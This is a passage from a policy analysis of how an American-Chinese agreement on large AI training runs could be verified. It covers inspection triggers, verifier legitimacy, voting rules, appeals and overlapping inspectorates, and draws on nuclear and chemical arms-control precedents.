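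Each government could still stop declaring its runs, start a matching run, restrict exports or leave the agreement. Stopping declarations would be easy and proportionate, but it would also end the warning they gave the accused state, and neither side restored the data exchange after the reciprocal suspensions under New START. Restricting exports could hurt more, but either government would need other countries to join in. An independent finding would help persuade them, so it is still useful against a great power even if the Security Council cannot act on it.

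The two governments could also agree on some responses when they sign. For instance, if monitors could not account for a month of activity at one cluster, the other side might gain the right to carry out extra inspections or to delay its own declarations for a month. Small penalties like these would not deter a government that expected a decisive advantage from a secret run, but they would suit ordinary disputes over missing records that might otherwise build into a crisis.

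### Triggers that need no accuser

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose automatic triggers because governments are reluctant to accuse one another. An unexplained pattern in the monitoring data would start an inspection without a request from any state, and the same rule would apply to great and small powers. The host could treat the visit as routine, and no government would have to expose a source.

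The main design choice is how much unexplained activity should set off the trigger. The invented threshold of 10²⁶ operations equals about 69 million chip-hours. If the trigger were set at 10% of this, a run using all 100,000 chips at the site would set it off after about three days, leaving 26 days to investigate before the run reached the threshold. At 50%, it would take more than 14 days to set off. A lower trigger leaves more time to investigate, but more faulty meters and lost logs will also set it off.

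Even a very accurate system would raise false alarms if it made enough checks. Suppose it checks 200 sites every day and one check in a thousand wrongly flags a violation. It would raise 73 false alarms a year, even if nobody violated the agreement. Imposing sanctions after every alarm would soon wreck the agreement. The number would be manageable if each alarm only obliged the operator to explain, and inspectors visited only when the explanation failed. If one explanation in ten failed, there would be about seven unnecessary visits a year, fewer than the 18 annual inspections New START allowed each side.

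The Iran deal contains the best-known attempt to make the response automatic as well. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto would therefore bring the sanctions back instead of blocking them. France, Germany and Britain used this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, according to the United Nations' *No Agreement on Way Forward, UN Political Chief Tells Security Council*. The procedure avoided a veto but still relied on three governments to make the accusation. Russia and China rejected it as legally flawed, and sanctions they do not recognise are much weaker than the ones they supported in 2006.

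The United States and China could reverse the usual rule for inspections in the same way, so that a visit would go ahead after an alarm unless both governments agreed to cancel it. The accused government could not block the visit alone, but the two could still dismiss an alarm within hours if faulty equipment had obviously caused it. If the host refused to let the inspectors in anyway, somebody would again have to decide how to respond.

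Automatic systems also give people something new to manipulate. A hacker working for one government could tamper with a power meter to get inspectors into a rival's cluster. A cheating operator could set off repeated harmless alarms so that inspectors stopped taking them seriously. Politicians might also misuse the record of alarms. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* warns that domestic opponents can use remaining uncertainty to demand more assurance, and a senator who wanted to leave the agreement could easily cite a list of unexplained alarms.

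A hidden cluster would not trigger any alarm, so a government or a whistleblower would still have to make an accusation, as the Iranian exiles did in 2002.

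## Who has a say in the verifying body

A government accused of hiding a cluster can dispute the evidence, or also deny that the verifier had any right to look. A verifier has legitimacy when states accept its right to inspect them and find fault with them. Legitimacy differs from independence, which concerns who controls the verifier, and from accuracy, which concerns how often its findings are right.

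The OPCW team that blamed Syria's air force for attacks in 2017 was probably right, but some states never accepted it. Russia and Syria argued that the Chemical Weapons Convention did not let its members create such a team, and that only the Security Council could assign blame. This objection served their interests, because Russia has a veto there. The weapons that inspectors found after Assad's fall support the team's conclusions, but they have no bearing on whether a majority of members had the authority to create it. Conversely, Iraq accepted the IAEA's inspectors during the 1980s and nobody disputed their right to be there, but they missed its secret nuclear programme.

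### What 128 agreements let the inspected side do

In 2026 a team at an AI-safety hackathon for researchers in Africa, Asia and Latin America coded 128 arms-control agreements from the Uppsala database. It scored them for access (the authority to see and inspect), burden (reporting and compliance duties) and recourse (the ability to challenge a finding). Access and burden rose almost together, while recourse lagged behind both. Inspection and heavy duties were concentrated in agreements between two states, while agreements with more members offered more consultation but weaker inspection powers. The team warned that an "IAEA for AI" might likewise give most countries a seat and a complaints procedure, while the states with the most computing power kept the real authority.

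Hackathon participants had 48 hours to write a report of four to eight pages, and one team member did the coding. Access and burden are also linked partly by definition, because giving one state the right to inspect a factory obliges another state to open it. Low recourse can mean different things too. New START had no appeal against a finding, but each side judged the other for itself and neither could bind the other, so an appeal mattered less than it would under a treaty whose board can condemn a state.

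The finding that wider membership weakens inspection fits poorly with the earlier counts by Chennery and colleagues, in which international bodies handled most challenge inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members and strong inspection rights, so wide membership does not have to weaken a verifier.

This kind of coding records whether a mechanism exists, but not which states it applies to. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty looks almost mild by its coded mechanisms, although it imposes some of the most unequal duties in arms control.

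### India and two treaties

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, sets different inspection rules for members that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 and those that had not. The five that had (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) have no duty to accept inspections. Every other member must let the IAEA inspect all its nuclear material. The five have since volunteered some civilian sites of their own choosing for inspection. They also promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but all five still have nuclear weapons.

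India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, calling it discriminatory. It also had security reasons, having lost a border war to China in 1962 and watched China test a bomb two years later. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and declared itself a nuclear-armed state after further tests in 1998. Staying out of the treaty brought it more than thirty years of restrictions on nuclear trade. In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers agreed to trade with India in return for IAEA inspections at the civilian sites it designated. India therefore gained much of what the treaty's members receive and kept its weapons.

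The Chemical Weapons Convention imposes the same duties on every member. The United States and Russia had to declare the world's two largest stockpiles and destroy them while inspectors watched. India joined at the start, declared a stockpile in 1997 and finished destroying it in 2009. India's decision to join this treaty but not the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty fits the view that unequal duties discourage membership, but India may also have joined because chemical weapons were worth far less to it than nuclear ones. Members' duties can also be less equal in practice than in the text. American law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and it bars inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis.

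The American-Chinese rule on training runs would resemble the Chemical Weapons Convention if any state could join on the same terms, but would be more like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty if the two governments kept training large models while pressing other states not to.

### Would a verifier run by two powers last?

The hackathon team's reading of this history supports an argument against leaving verification to Washington and Beijing:

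1. The worst risks of advanced AI, from misuse or loss of control, would reach countries that had no part in building it.
2. Whoever runs the verifier decides what counts as a violation and which suspicions to pursue.
3. If the United States and China run it alone, they make those decisions for everyone exposed to the risk, which is unfair.
4. States that have to follow rules they did not shape will evade them, leave, or build powerful AI of their own.
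5. The verifier needs those states, because some of them host data centres or supply the chip industry, so the arrangement will be unstable.

The argument about fairness is strong even if both powers are competent, because Washington and Beijing might agree to overlook each other's violations, and a third country would have no way to object. Fixed rules on what triggers an inspection would limit their discretion, but the two governments would still write those rules.

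The fourth premise is weaker. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been unequal since it took effect in 1970, yet only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never joined, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Most members apparently thought that inspections of their neighbours were worth the unequal terms. The hackathon team also points out that a state may protect itself by owning a bomb, but can't protect itself from a runaway AI by building another. A government that believed this would gain little from leaving, but one that saw AI mainly as a source of military and economic power might still refuse to join, as India did.

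Defenders of a two-power verifier can reply that only those two countries need checking at first, because most of the largest training runs take place there. Chennery and colleagues similarly recommend that governments oversee laboratories through bilateral arrangements in the near term, while states lay the groundwork for an international inspectorate. The American-Russian missile treaties also gave other countries no vote, and few people thought this made them illegitimate.

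This reply works while the rule binds only the two states that wrote it, but less well once they ask the United Arab Emirates to report on its data centres, or the Netherlands to stop selling chip-making machines to a violator. Early choices also tend to last. The 1967 cut-off still determines which states count as nuclear powers under the treaty. To avoid a similar result, the American-Chinese agreement could set out from the start how other states may join and when the members will reconsider who runs the secretariat.

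### What governments wanted in late 2026

The United States rejects a global verifier. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council on 23 September that Washington "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control for superintelligence", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. News' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026) reported that he urged other governments to regulate on behalf of their own people. Some of the reasons appear in the administration's 2025 action plan, which criticised international efforts for "burdensome regulations" and growing Chinese influence, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. None of this strictly rules out a bilateral check, and the United States and China agreed on their channel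 for AI incidents in the week Kratsios spoke.

China prefers to handle AI governance through the UN. It does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), and its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, promised to consult other countries there on major questions of AI governance (China Daily, 2026). China is much more suspicious of American plans. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that when Anthropic's chief executive published an essay proposing to slow AI development and withhold chips from China, the Chinese commerce ministry called it proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". China would probably see a verifier designed by the United States in the same way.

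China has also founded a body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement in July 2026. By November, a Chinese official counted 38 founding members (*China fördert konkreten Betrieb von Weltorganisation für KI-Zusammenarbeit*, 2026), and China had become the first to approve the agreement (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026). The international lawyer Magliveras (2026) explains that WAICO will start work after three ratifications and deal only with civilian AI. Its functions include matching suppliers with users, building skills and coordinating technical standards, but not inspection, so China's membership would not give outsiders access to its data centres.

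WAICO's rules do not give China a formal veto. The organisation's council decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority of the members voting, provided at least two-thirds of all members are present. If all 38 founders ratified, 18 votes could pass a decision at a meeting of 26 members, the minimum allowed. China's influence would come from having designed the organisation and from hosting it.

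The Finnish-Norwegian appeal favours a UN-based institution, but Hindustan Times (2026) points out that it creates no agency and no duty to test. Britain and France did not sign it. According to Xinhua, France nonetheless called for common rules within the UN that same week, while Russia wanted each state to decide on its own controls and any dialogue to proceed by consensus. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed both the appeal and the WAICO agreement, so the two do not yet represent opposing blocs. Still, Nabil argues in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that a single agency with a broad mandate would struggle with its members' competing priorities and values.

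Many poorer countries want a part in any arrangement that emerges. About two-thirds of speakers in the General Assembly's September debate mentioned AI, up from five four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, objected to developing countries being "mere recipients" of standards, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*. At WAICO's launch, António Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported.

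A country that could not judge the evidence would gain little from a seat. The Finnish-Norwegian appeal therefore also asks for countries in every region to have scientific expertise and "trusted evaluation". President Macron similarly called for countries to build the capacity to audit AI models "rather than depend on a handful of private actors", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Training evaluators in Nairobi and giving them chips to work with might help Kenya more than a vote in a council that relied on American and Chinese experts.

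### Votes and reserved seats

Voting rules affect who joins a body and what it can do afterwards. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), which its author calls a rough research note, compares the options. Unanimity makes joining safe, because no member can be outvoted, but it slows decisions. Majority voting is faster but puts off states that expect to lose. Weighted voting gives some members more votes, which attracts powerful states and often annoys poorer ones.

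Forethought blames the lack of weighted votes for the American decision to stay out of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining. But the United States and China both belong to ITER, a nuclear-fusion project where the European Union has about 45% of the votes and no other member has more than about 10%. Both can evidently accept weighted voting where less is at stake. Weighted voting would be harder for an AI verifier, because allocating votes by computing power would leave most members with almost none.

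In Intelsat, an early satellite organisation, major decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, which required some European support. After 60 days the extra share fell to 8.5%, which the United States could get without Europe. A similar rule would let smaller members of an AI agreement delay the two powers and make them explain themselves, without letting anyone block a decision permanently. But 60 days would be too long for deciding on an inspection, since the large site in the earlier example needed only 29 days to reach the threshold.

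The IAEA's board reserves seats for some countries instead of weighting votes. Wasil and colleagues describe how 13 of the 35 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, while the full membership elects the other 22. Those 13 can't carry a simple majority, which takes 18 votes, but together they can block any decision that needs two-thirds, which takes 24. The OPCW's council has no permanent seats. Regional groups share its 41 seats, and 16 of those seats normally go to the countries with the largest chemical industries in their regions. Russia has repeatedly lost elections to the council, which shows that a great power can lose its place. That possibility helps make the council acceptable to smaller states, but neither the United States nor China is likely to accept it in an AI body.

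Both would therefore probably join only if they had reserved seats on the board. Those seats would do less damage if the board voted only on budgets and general rules, and the head of the inspectorate could order visits without its approval.

### Mixed teams and the right to appeal

States can also take part in inspections. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let its members photograph one another's territory from unarmed aircraft. Officials from the observed country flew on board, several countries could share a flight, and any member could obtain copies of the images. A small state with no satellites could therefore examine the same pictures as the United States. Shared access did not stop the United States from leaving the treaty in 2020 or Russia from leaving in 2021.

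An American, a Chinese and a Kenyan engineer might inspect a data centre together. Neither the United States nor China could easily invent a finding with the other's engineer present, and the Kenyan could tell other governments whether the two had agreed to ignore something. But secrets would reach a third country, so the host might insist on information barriers, which would limit what all three engineers could see.

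Existing treaties give an inspected state only a limited right to appeal. Under the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, the state can take most disputes to a panel of three arbitrators, but not a finding by the board that the agency cannot rule out that nuclear material has gone missing, which is the finding a state would most want to challenge. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the inspected state respond earlier. Inspectors must share their preliminary findings within a day of finishing, the state can keep duplicate samples, and its written comments accompany the final report.

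An AI agreement could let an accused state demand a recount by a second team from preserved records. The unbiased verifier in the earlier example (90% detection, 5% false alarms) made 220 accusations in 1,000 cases. Suppose the accused state appeals every time, and the second team is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently of the first.

| | Before appeals | After appeals |
|---|---|---|
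| Correct accusations | 180 | 162 |
| False accusations | 40 | 2 |
| Share of accusations that are correct | 82% | 99% |
| Violations that escape a finding | 20 of 200 | 38 of 200 |

Appeals would remove nearly all the false accusations, but almost twice as many violations would be missed. That might be worthwhile where a finding leads to sanctions, but not where it leads only to another visit. Appeals would help less if the two teams tended to make the same mistakes, as they would if the records had been altered.

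Only the accused state benefits from this kind of appeal. Other members could have a right to challenge an all-clear, which would give countries outside the two powers some protection if those powers agreed to ignore violations. Reviewing all 780 all-clears would catch 18 of the 20 missed violations but also produce 38 new false accusations, so each member might have to limit itself to a few challenges a year. Monitoring would have to continue during any appeal, because a laboratory could otherwise use the delay to finish the run.

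## Agreements that combine several verifiers

Using several verifiers from the start, like appealing to a second team, helps only if they don't repeat each other's mistakes. Different verifiers have access to different evidence. A satellite shows roughly how much power a data centre can draw but not what its chips compute, while a national agency can read a laboratory's plans but may keep quiet about its own government. Their biases differ too. A Chinese agency would lean towards clearing a Chinese laboratory and American analysts towards accusing it, so a finding they agreed on would be more convincing than one from either alone.

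### When a second verifier adds confidence

Suppose two verifiers each miss 20% of violations. If their errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one does not make a miss by the other more likely, both miss only 4% of violations (20% of 20%). If they rely on the same forged records and so miss the same violations, together they still miss 20%.

The table below uses the earlier example of 1,000 cases with 200 violations. Each verifier also raises a false alarm in 5% of compliant cases. In the middle row, forged records hide 20 violations from both verifiers, and each verifier independently misses one in nine of the other 180.

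| The two verifiers' errors | Violations that both miss | Chance of a violation after two all-clears |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 8 of 200 | 1.1% |
| Partly shared | 22 of 200 | 3.0% |
| Identical | 40 of 200 | 5.0% |

A second verifier adds confidence only if it can notice violations that the first has missed. If both make identical errors, the chance of a violation after two all-clears would be 5.0%, the same as after one. Using a separate organisation does not guarantee different errors. Two inspectorates that read the same operator's logs may be less useful than one that reads the logs and also measures the power supply. Baker and colleagues group their six sources of evidence into those on the chip, those outside it and those that depend on people. For example, an employee might reveal a secret run even if the operator had forged every log.

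Verifiers can also become less careful when they know others are also checking. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear plants. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Scott Sagan argued that more guards might make the plants less secure. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, lists Sagan's three reasons: one fault may defeat the whole system, guards may leave the work to one another, and people who feel safer may take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation supported two of these. But Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, pointed out that such arguments don't show that extra guards bring no benefit, only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought.

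The same caution applies to inspectors. If each of the two independent verifiers relaxed because the other was there, and missed 45% of violations instead of 20%, the pair would miss about 20%. The agreement would then be paying for two verifiers but catching no more violations than one would have caught alone.

### Argentina, Brazil and the IAEA

In 1991 Argentina and Brazil, former nuclear rivals, created a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Argentine inspectors visit Brazilian sites and Brazilian inspectors visit Argentine ones. That December both countries signed an agreement with ABACC and the IAEA that also brought in the IAEA's inspectors. *The NSG decision on sensitive nuclear transfers* (Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich, 2012) describes the result as joint inspections by the two agencies.

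Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues (2021), who work for the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), report in *30 years of ABACC* that the agency carried out more than 3,200 inspections in its first 30 years. By 2021 it covered 75 facilities and other locations. ABACC and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plan their equipment purchases together and have agreed on about forty sets of procedures for sharing it.

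The agreement, as published by the IAEA, requires the IAEA to verify ABACC's findings, partly through its own measurements, but also requires both agencies to avoid unnecessary duplication. These duties conflict whenever a second measurement would be expensive. The agencies have dealt with this by sharing instruments and methods while drawing separate conclusions. Using equipment that belongs to a state or plant operator may also give the IAEA data it could not get with its own, according to an IAEA presentation. But if a shared meter gives a false reading, both agencies may reach the same wrong conclusion.

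The two inspectorates help compensate for each other's weaknesses. If ABACC cannot resolve a discrepancy, its secretariat reports the anomaly to a commission of officials from the two governments, which informs the country concerned. The two governments could therefore agree to keep an embarrassing anomaly quiet. The IAEA makes this harder because it reports to a board that includes many other states. ABACC gives each country direct knowledge of its neighbour's programme, which the IAEA's confidentiality rules would prevent it from sharing.

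The main dispute has been over whether one inspectorate can replace part of the other's work. According to Hiroshima for Peace's *Cooperation with the IAEA*, Brazil has argued that ABACC can substitute for the IAEA's additional protocol. That argument is weak, because the protocol is designed to help inspectors find undeclared nuclear work, whereas ABACC mostly checks what Brazil and Argentina declare. Similarly, even if American and Chinese inspectors knew each other's declared data centres well, inspectors would still need to look for hidden ones.

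### Euratom and the cost of watching another inspector work

Euratom, the European nuclear community, has had inspection powers since 1958. Its inspectors work for the European Commission and check civil nuclear material throughout the European Union. When the IAEA began inspecting under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s, most of the European sites on its list already had Euratom inspectors. The two organisations agreed on how to work together after what the European Commission (1979) called "lengthy and difficult discussions".

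At less sensitive plants, the IAEA sent as many inspectors as Euratom did, to watch the Euratom inspectors work. At plants that handled plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the two formed joint teams. Thorstensen and Chitumbo, then IAEA officials, judged both arrangements wasteful in *Safeguards in the European Union* (1995). The IAEA alone was spending 450 person-days a year on one uranium fuel plant. In 1990 the two organisations probably took more than 600 samples between them when about half as many would have been enough. They were also developing separate video surveillance systems.

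In 1992 the IAEA and Euratom replaced their earlier arrangements with the New Partnership Approach, whose principle was "one job, one person". One inspector now does a task for both organisations, and quality checks help each to reach its own conclusion. *How Euratom evaluates five years New Partnership Approach IAEA* notes that joint teams had often worked this way informally. Euratom inspectors could also install and remove sealed cameras for the IAEA, which would use devices to reveal tampering and show where the cameras had been. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, told its board that a genuine partnership was acceptable but delegating the agency's tasks to Euratom was not.

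This arrangement cut the IAEA's work at the uranium fuel plant from 450 person-days a year to 65. Its total effort in the countries concerned fell from about 3,000 person-days to 1,200, partly because two large facilities closed. But when one inspector does a job for two organisations, a mistake may affect both conclusions. The agencies accepted this added risk in return for lower costs, and tried to limit it through quality checks and seals.

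Neither organisation can overrule the other. The Commission can enforce its findings against companies, while the IAEA reports to its board. In the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026), Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the Commission, describes continuing disagreements over their roles. Euratom inspectors must take part in certain random inspections, but the IAEA gives only 24 to 48 hours' notice, so Euratom has to keep staff on standby. The IAEA now also assesses each country's nuclear activities as a whole, while Euratom deals mainly with plant operators. Mildenstein warns that applying "one job, one person" without Euratom would be legally complex, a view one would expect from the Commission.

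One case shows what the second inspectorate can add. IAEA inspectors used their wider rights of access to visit a site in an EU country and found nuclear material that was missing from the accounts. The operator had reported it as used up, discarded or turned into waste, but it was still on the site in unsuitable storage. The IAEA passed on its findings without taking enforcement action against the country, and the Commission, which had the legal power to act, issued a warning in June 2021. Comparing the two organisations' accounts would not have revealed the mistake, because both depended on the operator's reports.

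### Three designs for an AI agreement

Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala propose three layers of verification for a treaty with many members. First, a global network would gather data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud use, as well as information that companies volunteer. Second, inspectors would routinely visit the most important facilities and follow up unexplained patterns or requests from member states. Third, automatic triggers would start challenge inspections, so no one would have to make an accusation. The American-Chinese secretariat proposed in War on the Rocks would rely more on companies' own tamper-evident records, which it would compare with chip inventories.

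The third design is stricter. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requiring approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Both figures are far below the running example's invented threshold of 10²⁶, above which runs only have to be declared.

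| | Uppsala proposal | War on the Rocks | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who collects evidence | A global monitoring network and international inspectors | Companies, then a joint secretariat | A technical body, American and Chinese inspectors, and members' intelligence services |
| Who judges | Not specified; presumably member states, as at the OPCW | The two governments, using criteria they agree in advance | A council of the United States and China, by consensus |
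| Who responds | Not specified | The two governments | The council, or individual members |

Under the MIRI draft, a country would have to give the technical body supervised access to a laboratory's training code and data before a training run that needed approval. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. Each government would have its own inspector there, so neither would have to trust the other's report. But either inspector could block a harmless run. If each independently refused 5% of acceptable runs, almost 10% of those runs would be blocked.

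The draft gives national agencies a narrower job than the jurisdictional certification plan did. They would keep in touch with researchers, punish banned research and receive reports of accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and supply auditors to work inside high-risk organisations. In a version of the draft on the book website If Anyone Builds It, an international agency would do both instead. That would give other countries more reason to trust the auditors, but the American and Chinese governments might learn less from them.

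Members' intelligence services would be a central source of evidence. They could pass information to the technical body, which would have to give the United States and China everything it received, unfiltered. Each power could then check the official findings against its own secret evidence. Other members would not have the same right, so they would depend on the two powers to describe the evidence honestly. An intelligence service might also withhold its best information from a body that had to share it with a rival.

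The weakest part of the draft is its procedure for challenge inspections. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after the council approved the visit by consensus. China could therefore block an inspection if the United States suspected a hidden Chinese cluster. Inspectors already working at declared sites would not need a new vote, so the veto would matter most for undeclared sites, where the United States would have the least evidence.

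If the inspection were blocked, the draft would still let a member act alone on "credible evidence". The member should preferably try sanctions and other peaceful measures first, but could use sabotage and military strikes as a last resort. The council would review each such action, but because it decides by consensus, either power could presumably block a ruling against itself. A government could therefore be denied an inspection but still be allowed to bomb the suspected site. Letting inspections start automatically, as the Uppsala paper suggests, would give that government a better chance to find out whether its suspicion was correct.

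### A suspected breach, step by step

Verification of the American-Chinese rule could combine company records and a joint secretariat for routine checks with automatic triggers to start inspections. Any verifier could start an inquiry that no single government could stop. The example below is invented, and the same procedure would apply to an American laboratory.

A Chinese laboratory declares a training run on 100,000 chips at its main site. It says its other 50,000 chips, at a second site, are only answering customers' questions. Soon after the declared run begins, the second site's records no longer account for what its chips are doing. The days in the table are counted from that point.

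| When | Who acts | What they can see | Where they could be blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the declared run | The Chinese national agency | The laboratory's plans and chip inventory | The laboratory could leave things out, or Beijing could tell the agency to stay silent |
| During the run | The joint secretariat | Chip-hours and commitments to the records, but not the code | The operator could send traffic around the recording devices |
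| Throughout | American intelligence | Power and cooling equipment at both sites | China can't stop the satellites, but they can't show what the chips compute |
| Day 6 | The secretariat's automatic alarm | 6.9 million unexplained chip-hours at the second site | False logs could keep the total below the trigger |
| Day 8 | The Chinese agency | The operator's explanation, internal logs and staff | The agency could accept a bad explanation to protect its government |
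| Day 9 | American, Chinese and third-country inspectors | Chips, cables and preserved records | The host could refuse to let them in |
| Days 12 to 16 | The neutral data centre | Encrypted records, from which it releases only a test result | The laboratory could withhold or destroy the records |
| Day 16 | The two governments | The test result and the inspectors' report | Either could reject a joint judgement, but not prevent the other from reaching its own |

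The alarm goes off when unexplained activity reaches 10% of the threshold, which 50,000 chips would do in about six days. A secret run at that rate would reach the full threshold on day 58. The procedure leaves governments 42 days to respond after the test result. Three two-week delays, perhaps over visas, the list of inspectors and the transfer of records, would use up all that time. Each step needs a deadline, and the agreement should treat missing one as itself a breach of procedure.

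The Chinese agency would have a chance to explain before the inspectors arrived, but it could not cancel the visit by approving the operator's account. Otherwise Beijing could end the inquiry by ordering the agency to accept whatever the operator said.

The table lists more verifiers than independent sources of evidence. The secretariat, the Chinese agency and the neutral data centre would all use records from the laboratory's equipment. If the operator fed false data into the recording devices, all three might clear the second site, and inspectors who read only those records would add little.

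Inspectors could learn more by examining the cables. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using fast links to connect the chips within small groups, for example of 128, but allowing only slow links out of each group. The chips could still answer users' questions, but they could not efficiently train one large model together. If the laboratory had accepted this limit at its second site, a fast cable between groups would be evidence of a violation even if the logs showed none. Inspectors would have to repeat the check, because an operator could replace a cable after they left.

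An engineer at the second site could also report the run. The MIRI draft would protect such whistleblowers from retaliation and have members offer asylum to them and their families. Whistleblowers might be mistaken or have a grievance, but their evidence would not depend on the recording devices. It would therefore be especially useful in exposing a hidden site, where there would be no recording devices to set off an alarm.

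### Disagreements, delays and leaks

If two verifiers make independent errors, the figures used at the start of this section imply that they would disagree in 140 of the 1,000 cases. A violation would have occurred in 64 of those, or 46%, so a split result would leave the governments unsure whether one had occurred. Both verifiers would report a violation in 130 cases, and they would be right in 128 of those.

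As with appeals, a second opinion is most useful before a penalty. One accusation could be enough to start an inspection, while serious penalties could require two based on different evidence. Under that rule, the 64 violators that only one verifier had caught would escape serious penalties unless an inspection found more evidence. If an agreement treated every accusation as proof, it would impose penalties in 78 of the 800 compliant cases, almost twice as many as with one verifier.

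Conflicting reports would also give governments an excuse to choose the one they preferred. If the Chinese agency cleared the second site and American analysts alleged a violation there, each government could cite its own experts. A third report would help only if it relied on evidence that neither side controlled. The two governments should therefore agree on which tests can settle a dispute before one arises, since each would later favour the test most likely to support its position.

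Waiting for every verifier to finish would slow any response. Under the rule on training runs, Washington could reduce the delay by starting to prepare its response when the alarm went off on day 6, without waiting for the data centre's result on day 16.

Each extra verifier that holds sensitive records also gives spies another target. If each of five bodies had an independent 2% chance of leaking a laboratory's secrets in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 9.6%. The MIRI draft would increase this risk by giving both governments everything the technical body learned, including information about each other's facilities.

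The two governments could reduce the risk by keeping full records only at the neutral data centre and giving other verifiers yes-or-no answers. But then all the verifiers would rely on the same records, and one successful forgery could deceive them all. It would probably be safer to restrict the detailed records this way while letting other verifiers collect evidence that reveals less about how a laboratory works, such as power readings and cable layouts. A rival could still learn something about the site's capacity from this evidence, so the governments would have to decide how much exposure to accept in exchange for a separate check.
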